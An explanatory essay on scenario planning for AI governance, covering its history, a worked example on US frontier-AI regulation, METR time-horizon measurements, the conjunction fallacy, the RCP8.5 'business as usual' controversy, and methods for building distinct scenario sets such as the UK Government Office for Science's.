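# Scenario planning for AI governance: distinct futures, signposts and disconfirming evidence

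## Where scenario planning came from and what it is used for in AI governance

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write a small set of contrasting scenarios, each a coherent account of one way the future could go given stated assumptions, and then check how their plans would fare in each. Armies and oil companies have used the method for decades. More recently, it has spread to AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, international agreements and company rules that steer how artificial intelligence develops.

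### Origins

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces scenario planning to the 1950s and the work of the French government, the US military and the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that then worked mainly for the US Air Force. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, became the best-known early practitioner. He studied nuclear war and had no past cases to work from, because no two nuclear powers had fought one. He wrote out in steps how such a war might start, spread and stop, and used these accounts to find where American policy would break down.

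Royal Dutch Shell brought scenario planning into business. In the early 1970s, most oil companies planned by assuming that the steady growth of the previous twenty years would continue. Pierre Wack, a French planner at Shell, and a small group of colleagues looked instead at the exporting governments. They noticed that some already earned more than they could usefully spend and had little reason to keep increasing production. Their 1972 scenarios therefore included a sharp rise in the oil price. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Arab producers cut output, and by January 1974 the price had roughly quadrupled. The episode made the method famous, whether or not the scenarios did Shell much good.

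Intelligence agencies had meanwhile developed a related tool for the narrower purpose of warning of an attack. During the Cold War, American and British analysts kept lists of indicators, which were steps that Soviet forces would probably have to take before attacking, such as calling up reservists, moving fuel and ammunition forward, and sending submarines to sea. Analysts checked the list at regular intervals and noted what had changed. An indicator list shows a watch officer what to look at today, which Kahn's and Wack's narratives did not do by themselves. Unlike those narratives, it contains no story about why a war might come.

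The two practices have since become more closely linked. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, in *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* (2017), propose working backwards from each finished scenario to the faint early signs that should be visible now if that future were coming, and then searching for those signs. They also cite a warning by the management scholar Henry Mintzberg that managers who have a set of scenarios may wait for the events in them and miss events that the scenarios left out.

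### The usual steps, on one example

Most practitioners follow an approach called "intuitive logics", which Chermack and colleagues trace to Kahn and Wack. Participants mainly discuss cause and effect in a workshop, using mathematical models only as support, if at all. Rowe and colleagues found versions with six to fourteen steps, though six are enough to show the logic.

A hypothetical company that trains frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, must decide how to organise its dealings with regulators over the next two years. It begins with a **focal question**, one tied to a decision and a date: who will set binding rules for frontier AI in the United States on 31 December 2028?

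Next the planners list the **driving forces** that could affect the answer. Here they would include the pace of AI progress, accidents and misuse, public opinion, industry lobbying, the ambitions of state legislatures, and US-China relations.

They then sort the forces. Planners call a development a *predetermined element* if it is already settled whichever scenario comes true. Wack liked to explain this with the Ganges: once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper basin, people downstream can be sure of a flood within days. The company's planners can be equally sure of some dates. The Congress that Americans elected in November 2026 sits until 3 January 2029, and the current presidential term runs until 20 January 2029, so the election of November 2028 cannot change who signs a bill before the company's date, though a death or resignation could. A remaining force that matters greatly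 and could go more than one way is a **critical uncertainty**. The company has three: whether Congress passes a strong law, whether any state enforces one of its own, and whether the United States and China reach an agreement.

Sorting settled developments from critical uncertainties deserves more care than it usually gets. A mistake about a critical uncertainty spoils one or two scenarios, but a development that planners wrongly treat as settled goes into all of them. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of five futures for British officials, finds that AI capabilities keep growing in every scenario, even the slowest. That judgement is reasonable on the record so far, but if it is wrong, all five scenarios are wrong.

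From the critical uncertainties the planners build the **scenarios**. The company's set has four paths, a path being the sequence of developments that leads from today to an end state. The planners check the end states in the order below and stop at the first that fits:

- **Path D:** a verified US-China agreement limiting frontier training is in force.
- **Path A:** a federal law lets a regulator block a frontier model.
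- **Path B:** there is no such federal law, but at least one state enforces a frontier AI law.
- **Path C:** none of these.

The fifth step is to work out the **implications**. On path A, the company needs people who can take a model through a single federal approval. On path B, it needs lawyers in several state capitals, and on path D, engineers who can show inspectors what its data centres are doing. On path C, customers and the courts matter more than any specialised regulator. Good records of training runs and safety tests would be useful on all four paths, so the company can start on those at once. It might delay hiring in the state capitals, which is useful only on path B.

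Finally, **signposts** are observable events or measurements that are more likely on some paths than on others. A state attorney general's first lawsuit under a frontier AI law would be one, because it would be evidence for B. The company can hire its state lawyers then, if there is still time.

### Risk, deep uncertainty and the case of AI

A fire insurer does not know which houses will burn, but can use long records to estimate how many will. This is *risk*, where the possible outcomes are known and people can agree on their probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Planners now speak of *deep uncertainty* when people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes.

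The Government Office for Science goes further and says that more data or calculation cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That is too strong as a general claim, because evidence does resolve some disputes about AI, and there would be little point in watching for signposts if it did not. In practice, though, the evidence may arrive after the decision has been made.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, vary widely. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected the main estimates in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study that language models drafted and RAND staff directed and checked. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour,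 a similar-sounding milestone, was 2116. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey one year before. Some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years. Different definitions explain part of the spread, but Sarma and colleagues stress that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

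Legislators cannot wait for them to agree. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the Act entered into force in August 2024 with rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal had lacked. Three years is not slow for a law of that size, but the technology changed while legislators were writing it. They also have little precedent to draw on, whereas regulators of medicines and aircraft can study decades of approvals and accidents.

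Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AI with defence planning. Military staffs disagree about how probable a war over Taiwan is, but they prepare for one anyway because it is plausible and the consequences would be grave. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for a range of AI futures in the same way, leaving the exact arrival date open. The argument is persuasive for preparations that are cheap or useful in many futures. It is less useful for deciding on an expensive measure that would help in only one future, because that decision depends on how probable that future is.

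Several public bodies have published scenario sets with this purpose. The UK Government Office for Science produced its first set quickly for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, after consulting more than 70 experts. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, it deliberately left out any largely benign future. The office published this set in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026 with the current five scenarios, which range from a slowdown in AI progress to a rapid take-off. Both sets omit any action by the UK government so that officials can add their own policy and test how well it works.

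The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has four scenarios for how AI innovation might advance or slow down by 2030. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published its own set in 2025. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) spent a day in spring 2025 working through possible futures for AI and national security with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start with the most challenging cases and describes its findings as preliminary.

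### METR's time horizon

People who write or monitor such scenarios need a measure of how fast AI is improving. The most common is the time horizon used by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a collection of tasks as quickly as they can. The typical time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. An AI system then attempts each task six times. Success is usually frequent on short tasks and rare on long ones, and METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve, a logistic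 curve, to the results. One way to write it is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where p is 0.8, and it is always shorter. If b were 1, for instance, a system with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would have an 80% horizon of 5 hours.

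METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when the best systems stood at about 50 minutes. By February 2026 the figure was about 12 hours, and METR was running short of tasks hard enough to test newer models. In May it cautioned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives the latest value as up to 27 hours for publicly available models, doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about three and a half working days, less than the "work week" described in some press accounts.

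The doubling time matters a great deal to anyone drafting rules. Doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase in a year and a hundredfold increase in two. METR's original long-run trend of doubling every six to seven months would give only about an eleven- to sixteenfold increase over the same two years. A law that takes two years to pass would therefore apply to very different systems in the two cases. Nobody knows whether either trend will last that long.

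The trend is also better established than any single value on it. One of the measure's main developers, in a note for METR (2026), gave the example of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. Its estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human completion times behind METR's chart and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. Individual horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The new, longer tasks add further uncertainty because most of their human times are estimates. It would be unwise to base an important decision on whether a model's horizon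 has passed, say, 25 hours.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do, though people often misread it as the time the system can work on its own. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A system with a 27-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks that would take a person 27 hours, so a manager cannot hand over any job of up to that length. The test tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most office work depends on knowing the organisation and the people in it. The horizon also varies greatly by type of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

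The November update included some tasks that a computer cannot grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas every model from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

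Faisal also cites a comparison by the writer and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam estimated that the time horizon on employees' real tasks, at an 80% success rate, was about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 times as long for OpenAI and 33 times as long for Google. Naam made his own adjustments to reach these figures, but OpenAI itself has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its staff than on METR's original ones.

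## How a scenario differs from a prediction

If the time horizon that METR measures keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double about seven more times by 31 December 2028 and reach roughly 3,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Someone who says this will happen is making a prediction, and a measurement on that date will show how far off it was. A planner creates a scenario by supposing that the time horizon does reach that figure and asking what Congress, the states and China would do next. The planner has not claimed that the trend will last, so a slowdown in 2027 would make the scenario less useful without making the planner wrong.

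### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

In practice people use the word "scenario" for both. Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, sort scenarios by the question that the user wants answered. They note that Herman Kahn would not have accepted predictive work as scenarios at all, but they include it because so many practitioners do. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The Field of Scenarios*, set out the two versions of each kind:

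| Kind | Question | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | Forecast: the most likely development. What-if: what follows if a specified event occurs. |
| Exploratory | What can happen? | External: developments outside the user's control. Strategic: possible results of the user's own decisions. |
| Normative | How can we reach a target? | Preserving: by adjusting the present system. Transforming: by changing a system that blocks the target. |

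The four governance paths are external exploratory scenarios for the company that uses them, since none of them depends on what the company does.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a predictive scenario, a dated story in which AI companies build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story their best guess, write that their "goal is predictive accuracy", and say it is not a recommendation. They wrote it one period at a time, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They reached the "race" ending first, then added a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The scenario therefore also has a what-if element and a small normative one.

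*AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, is exploratory. The office states that its five scenarios are not predictions, and it does not estimate their likelihood. It expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or to move from one into another.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, then wrote a normative scenario. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. The authors call this "Plan A" because it is "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". (It resembles path D in the worked example, not path A.) Timewell, a Japanese website, reports that they give Plan A a 3 to 15% chance of happening and an all-out race 25 to 50%. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview from August 2026, gives 5 to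 20% for Plan A "or something like it", and the looser wording may explain the difference. By either estimate, the authors are recommending a future that they think will probably not happen, which is normal in a normative scenario but would be very odd in a forecast.

Goeminne and Mutombo expect most real scenarios to be hybrids, and all three AI documents fit this expectation to some degree. *AI 2040*, for example, includes a plain forecast that, without decisive action by the two governments, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. It therefore makes more sense to ask what kind of claim a given sentence makes than to classify a whole document.

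### Why a detailed story seems likely

Scenario writers make a story convincing by adding causes, dates and motives. Each addition can only lower the probability of the whole. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

because B happens in every case in which both happen. People accept this rule in the abstract and break it as soon as the extra detail fits the picture.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named the error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, 142 students at the University of British Columbia read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable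 because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested stories about the future. In April 1982 they asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average answer was 2.2%. The other half estimated the probability of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood. Their average was 3.1%. (The averages are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less.)

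In July 1982 the two psychologists tried the same design on 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The averages were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters also put the probability of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22% by itself and at 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

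People often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, and a causal link between the events seems to be much of the reason. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a randomly chosen man, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question instead gave the age to one man and the heart attack to another, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. Scenario writers try to link events by cause and effect, so they strengthen the feature that seems to mislead people.

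Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted himself. Perhaps the mention of Poland gave one group a good idea that the other had missed, and 0.47% was the better estimate for both questions. In that case the error was a lack of imagination, which scenarios can help to correct. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to judge probabilities. The Istanbul result supports their objection whatever the explanation, because a few added words of story changed professional estimates by a factor of three.

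The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised a different objection, which Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. He argued that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. The 1983 experiments partly bear this out. When students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% committed the fallacy. When students estimated how many of 100 men fell into each group instead, 25% did. When they first had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55, 11% did. Thinking in frequencies is therefore a remedy for questions about groups, but it is harder to apply to a war or a law, where there is no obvious set of 100 cases to imagine.

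The arithmetic of long stories is unforgiving. Suppose that a writer explains how Congress comes to pass the law in path A: an accident leads to hearings, the hearings to a bill, and so on for ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. For an even chance, every step would have to be about 93% likely. Readers tend to check the steps one at a time, find each of them reasonable, and carry that impression over to the whole. In *Burdensome Details*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the point to futurists, whose audiences may accept a large bundle of unsupported claims because a few strong ones sit in the middle.

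People also misuse this calculation to underestimate a path's probability. The 11% is the probability of one exact story, whereas path A requires only that the law pass. If Congress had a 30% chance of passing such a law by some other route whenever the story failed, the probability of path A would be 0.107 + 0.893 × 0.3, or about 37.5%. (All these figures are invented for illustration.) Likewise, multiplying out the steps of *AI 2027* shows only that events will probably not follow that exact story, which its authors would grant. The calculation is a stronger objection to a plan such as *AI 2040*, because a plan usually needs most of its steps to succeed and can fail in many ways, each unlikely by itself.

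### The most likely year and the median year

A single date can mislead as badly as a long story. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 7% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, then 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the remaining 44% spread thinly over later years or "never". (These numbers are also invented.) The most likely year, called the *mode*, is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is an 84% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The *median*, the date by which the probability reaches 50%, falls in 2030.

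The title of *AI 2027* has a similar history, which the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* describes. When the team began drafting in 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. By publication in April 2025 it had moved to 2028, and co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2031. The authors still thought 2027 was the most likely single year, and they kept the title.

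Many readers took *AI 2027* as a confident forecast of when AGI would arrive. On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword explaining that they did not know when it would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year, and that their medians had been somewhat later. By January 2026 *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and others had reported that Kokotajlo was pushing back his timeline, but according to the AI Futures Project several of them compared the old mode with newer medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Both forecasts had therefore moved later, but part of the change in the headlines came from mixing the two statistics. The team said that it had contacted every publication and that the only one to reply denied any error.

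The AI Futures Project conceded that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. That seems to me an understatement, because far more people see a title than read a footnote.

The way a scenario is written may also bias it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote each period by asking what would come next. Suppose a project has ten stages, and each most likely takes three months but takes five on average, because a stage can overrun by many months but can't finish more than three months early. A scenario that gives every stage its most likely length lasts 30 months, while the project takes 50 on average. A scenario built this way therefore tends to put events too early, even if the writer judges every step well.

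### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate researchers have argued for years about RCP8.5, a scenario that many people came to treat as a prediction. To estimate future warming, researchers feed assumed emissions into climate models. For the 2014 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, they used four scenarios called Representative Concentration Pathways. RCP8.5 was the highest, and is named for its 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating in 2100.

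RCP8.5's developers designed it as a high-emissions scenario, but both scientists and popular writers widely described it as "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). RCP8.5 assumed little or no climate policy, while the three lower pathways all assumed some, so researchers who wanted to show what policy could achieve used it for comparison. "No climate policy" then came to mean "if we carry on as we are", and finally "where we are heading". In 2020, Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* said RCP8.5 was meant to show a "business as usual" world, even though the article was about researchers who disputed that label.

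In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked their colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They wanted more realistic baselines for policy. The worst-case scenario, RCP8.5, required a roughly fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which looked less and less plausible as renewable energy became cheaper. Scientific American reported a related worry, that an unreasonably pessimistic scenario could make the goals of the Paris Agreement look less achievable than they are.

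Two defenders replied. The climatologist Michael Mann answered the same day. In *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Mann (2020) accused the critics of being misleading themselves. He likened their commentary to an earlier article by Hausfather, which had put likely warming under business as usual at about 3°C, when people usually cited 3 to 5°C from IPCC projections. In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual", and said the last IPCC report had already suggested doing so, but he did not find the change "very substantive".

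Other defenders pointed out that emissions are only one source of uncertainty. The climate may respond more strongly than expected, and warming soils and forests may release carbon. A planner designing a sea wall therefore has good reason to consider very high warming, whatever the most likely emissions are. This justifies studying an extreme scenario but not calling it business as usual, and Hausfather and Peters were right about the name. Schmidt underrated the label's importance, because many readers never saw the assumptions behind RCP8.5 and had only the label to tell them how probable it was.

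The scenario designers have since changed their practice. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) present the set that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC assessment. They judge that the emissions in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. They also find that many of the old low-emission pathways no longer match what has happened since 2020. The new medium scenarios start from current policy. The designers want emissions in "High" to be as high, and in "Very Low" as low, as they consider plausible. They attach no probabilities, but they expect the scenarios at the edges to be less likely than those in the middle.

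Matthew Dahlhausen (2026) points out in *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7* that the new set has no baseline scenario. Its medium scenario, which assumes current policy, leads to about 2.9°C of warming. The defenders' point about the physics still holds, because warming under the new High scenario could exceed 4°C by 2100 despite the lower emissions, according to the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium's *Scenarios for CMIP7*.

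The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published the complaint that nobody had formally assessed what "highest plausible" means. The complaint has some force, since Van Vuuren and colleagues themselves call plausibility a subjective judgement. Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, acknowledges that the designers intend the High scenario to be exploratory and not a reference.

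The old "business as usual" label still had consequences in May 2026. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, quotes a post in which the US president announced that a UN climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Researchers had dropped an assumption about emissions that no longer seemed plausible, and the president treated this as a failed prediction. The mistake was his, but a few years of loose wording in respected journals were enough to cause it.

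### What "this is not a prediction" achieves

A disclaimer like the one the Government Office for Science prints has a legitimate use. With it in place, civil servants can examine an unpleasant future without implying that the government expects it, and careful readers know not to look for a probability.

There is less reason to think that a disclaimer changes how other readers judge the story. Tversky and Kahneman went further than a disclaimer and showed 58 students the correct argument about Linda, that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, next to the incorrect argument that she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The incorrect argument convinced 65% of them. This evidence is indirect, because the students were not reading scenarios, but it suggests that a one-sentence disclaimer at the front will not correct the impression left by forty pages of vivid narrative.

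A report can also make predictions outside its scenarios. In the foreword to *AI Scenarios 2030*, the British government's chief scientific adviser writes that the scenarios are not predictions, and then that AI will clearly have a profound impact by 2030. The second statement is a prediction, and probably a good one. The office also expects a few companies to continue to dominate frontier AI. Readers should hold the office to both predictions, because the disclaimer applies only to the five scenarios.

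*AI 2040* is a recommendation, but it still depends on factual claims that could be wrong. According to the interview summary, the plan relies on about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI being in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. If the true share were 80%, inspectors could miss a great deal and the plan would be much weaker, however desirable its goal.

A fair test of a scenario is whether its authors can name an observation that would make them change it. Van Vuuren and colleagues pass this test because they dropped pathways at both ends of the range when the evidence changed. The Government Office for Science would find it harder to pass, because it expects the real future to include elements of every scenario, so almost any state of the world in 2030 would fit the set. That does little harm when a department uses the scenarios to test a policy, but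 nobody could later say whether the set had been right. Kokotajlo and his co-authors instead risked being shown wrong by making concrete predictions in *AI 2027* so that people could check them years later.

Spending can also reveal an unstated prediction. If the company in the worked example prints "not a prediction" above all four paths and then hires lawyers only in the state capitals, its managers are acting as if they expect path B. They may have good reasons, but they should write down the probability they are acting on.

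### Rules for presenting scenarios

Practitioners offer a fair amount of advice on presenting scenarios, but very few experiments have tested it. The evidence for most of the following rules comes from single cases or from psychology experiments on other material.

A scenario report should state its purpose first, in words that a journalist could copy. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, advises scenario teams to define their objectives very well and to fit the analysis to them, though this is professional advice rather than a research finding. *AI 2040* put its purpose into the name "Plan A", and Axios' *First look* (2026) called it a "prescription", in contrast to the group's earlier report "predicting dire outcomes". This is only weak support for the advice, because it is one accurate news story from an outlet that had seen the text in advance.

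Scenario writers should avoid the labels "base case" and "business as usual". The best evidence for this is RCP8.5, which is strong for a case history because the misreading lasted for years and affected specialists too. Analysts often need a reference against which to measure a policy, but they can name it after its assumption, for example "current policies continue", as climate modellers now do.

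All the scenarios in a set should have about the same length and detail. The conjunction experiments support this indirectly, because if added causes make an outcome seem more probable, the scenario with the most causes has an unfair advantage. However, the items in those experiments were only a sentence or two long, and equal detail only makes the overestimates more even across scenarios. A team that wants probabilities from its readers should also ask them to estimate the parts of a scenario before the whole and, where the question allows, to answer with a number of cases out of 100.

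Scenarios should have neutral names. This rule is plausible, but there seems to be no direct test of it. Two of the British scenarios in which AI progress continues at a similar pace are called "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy". The first name sounds more attractive, so a reader could prefer that scenario before reading either. Letters are plainer but harder to remember, and they are not quite neutral either, since "Plan A" usually means the preferred plan. There is better evidence, from *AI 2027*, against putting a year in the title.

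A scenario's assumptions should be stated next to its results. Van Vuuren and colleagues, for instance, state that their emissions scenarios ignore the damage climate change would do to the economy, an omission that matters most in the High scenario. Publishing assumptions in a technical paper is not enough. The assumptions behind RCP8.5 were public from the start, but they were lost as its results passed from climate models to impact studies and then to newspapers. "About 2.9°C if current policies continue" is harder to misquote than "about 2.9°C" because the condition is part of the same phrase.

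## What makes a set of futures distinct

Suppose the company in the worked example writes two stories about a federal AI law. In one, an accident leads to hearings, and in spring 2027 Congress gives a regulator the power to block frontier models, to general relief. In the other, a similar accident and hearings lead a bitterly divided Congress to pass the same law in autumn 2028. Although the stories differ in mood and timing, they are one scenario, because anyone following Congress would see the same steps in the same order and the company would need the same staff.

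Scenarios are distinct if they differ in what causes them, in what an observer would see before the end date, and in what the decision-maker should do. A planner who neglects causes may end up with several scenarios that rest on the same assumption and fail if it is wrong. If two scenarios have different causes but look alike until the end date, both may be worth keeping, but no signpost will distinguish them in time, so the decision-maker has to prepare for both. If they call for the same action, the planner can merge them for that decision.

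A difference in speed makes two futures distinct only when it changes which action to take. If a law could take effect either before or after a company releases its next model, the company has a decision to make about the release. The planners should then write the scenarios around the date the law takes effect instead of calling them "fast" and "slow".

Distinctness depends partly on the decision, so a set of futures can suit one user and not another. The British Department of Health and Social Care used only three of the five scenarios from the Government Office for Science. It wanted to know how the health system would use highly capable AI, so it assumed such AI would exist and left out the two scenarios in which progress slows.

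### Four construction methods

The simplest method is the *two-by-two matrix*. Planners pick the two most important critical uncertainties, give each two extreme values, draw them as crossing axes and write one scenario for each quadrant. A group can do this in a day, and people remember the result.

The two axes leave out every other difference between the futures. If the company chose a US-China agreement and a federal law as its axes, paths B and C would fall into the same quadrant, because they differ only in whether a state enforces its own law. The axes may also be related. If an agreement would almost always bring a federal law, and a law would rarely come without an agreement, two of the four quadrants are nearly empty. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, add that a workshop has time for only a few factors and tends to drift towards familiar futures. Scenario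 planning is supposed to correct that drift, but they describe the evidence that it does as mixed.

*General morphological analysis* can handle more uncertainties. Planners list the possible values of each one, identify pairs of values that can't occur together, and discard every combination that contains such a pair. They then choose a small, spread-out subset of the remaining combinations. Six uncertainties with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but planners only have to judge 15 × 25 = 375 pairs of values.

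Checking values in pairs will miss sets of three that are impossible together even though each pair is possible. People also tend to rule out whatever they find hard to imagine, which is a poor guide to what can happen. Choosing the final subset requires further judgement, usually a lot of it.

In *cross-impact balances*, experts score how strongly each value of one uncertainty favours or hinders each value of another, often on a scale from −3 to +3, instead of giving each pair a yes or no. They then add up the scores. A combination is consistent if no uncertainty would have a higher total with a different value.

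An invented example shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose that a US-China agreement adds 2 to the score for a federal law and takes 2 from the score for no law, while the lack of an agreement adds −1 and +1 respectively. Without an agreement, "no law" beats "law" by +1 to −1, so the experts would discard a federal law without an agreement, which is path A. Then someone remembers public alarm about AI, and the experts decide that high alarm adds 2 to "law" and takes 2 from "no law". The scores without an agreement become

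law: −1 + 2 = +1  no law: +1 − 2 = −1

and path A is consistent after all. One forgotten influence had removed a whole path. The method also needs many judgements: nine yes-or-no uncertainties require 9 × 8 × 4 = 288 scores. And like morphological analysis, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, it produces an end state without the events that lead there.

In *scenario discovery*, analysts run a computer model thousands of times with different assumptions, mark the runs in which a plan fails, and look for a simple description of the assumptions behind the failures. Each set of assumptions they find becomes a scenario. Suppose a plan fails in 2,000 of 10,000 runs, and 1,500 runs share two assumptions, slow courts and rapid AI progress. If the plan fails in 1,200 of those 1,500, the scenario contains 60% of all failures (its *coverage*), and 80% of its runs are failures (its *density*).

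Scenario discovery produces scenarios that are certain to matter for the decision, because analysts define them by whether the plan works. However, the method requires a model that people have reason to trust. Water managers have usable models of rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a comparable model of how Congress would respond to an AI accident. For AI governance, the method is therefore more useful for narrow questions, such as the demand for computing power, than for the future of the law.

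### The British set

The Government Office for Science combined workshops with morphological analysis. In 2023 it chose five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitics. Each had two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and discarded the combinations it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

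The vote removed eight futures that had passed the plausibility check. Voting is also an awkward way to choose a varied set, because variety depends on the whole set and people can easily vote for five scenarios that are each interesting but rather similar. The office reduced this risk by explicitly asking for diversity.

For the 2026 edition, the office made labour displacement a separate, sixth uncertainty after reviewers objected that the old version mixed how widely people use AI with its effect on jobs. The office also replaced the two extremes with a scale from 1 to 5. The ends of the scale mark the limits of what it finds plausible by 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means further progress. It rewrote all the narratives but kept many of the 2023 themes, and added Augmented Growth to balance the risks with more opportunities.

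| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

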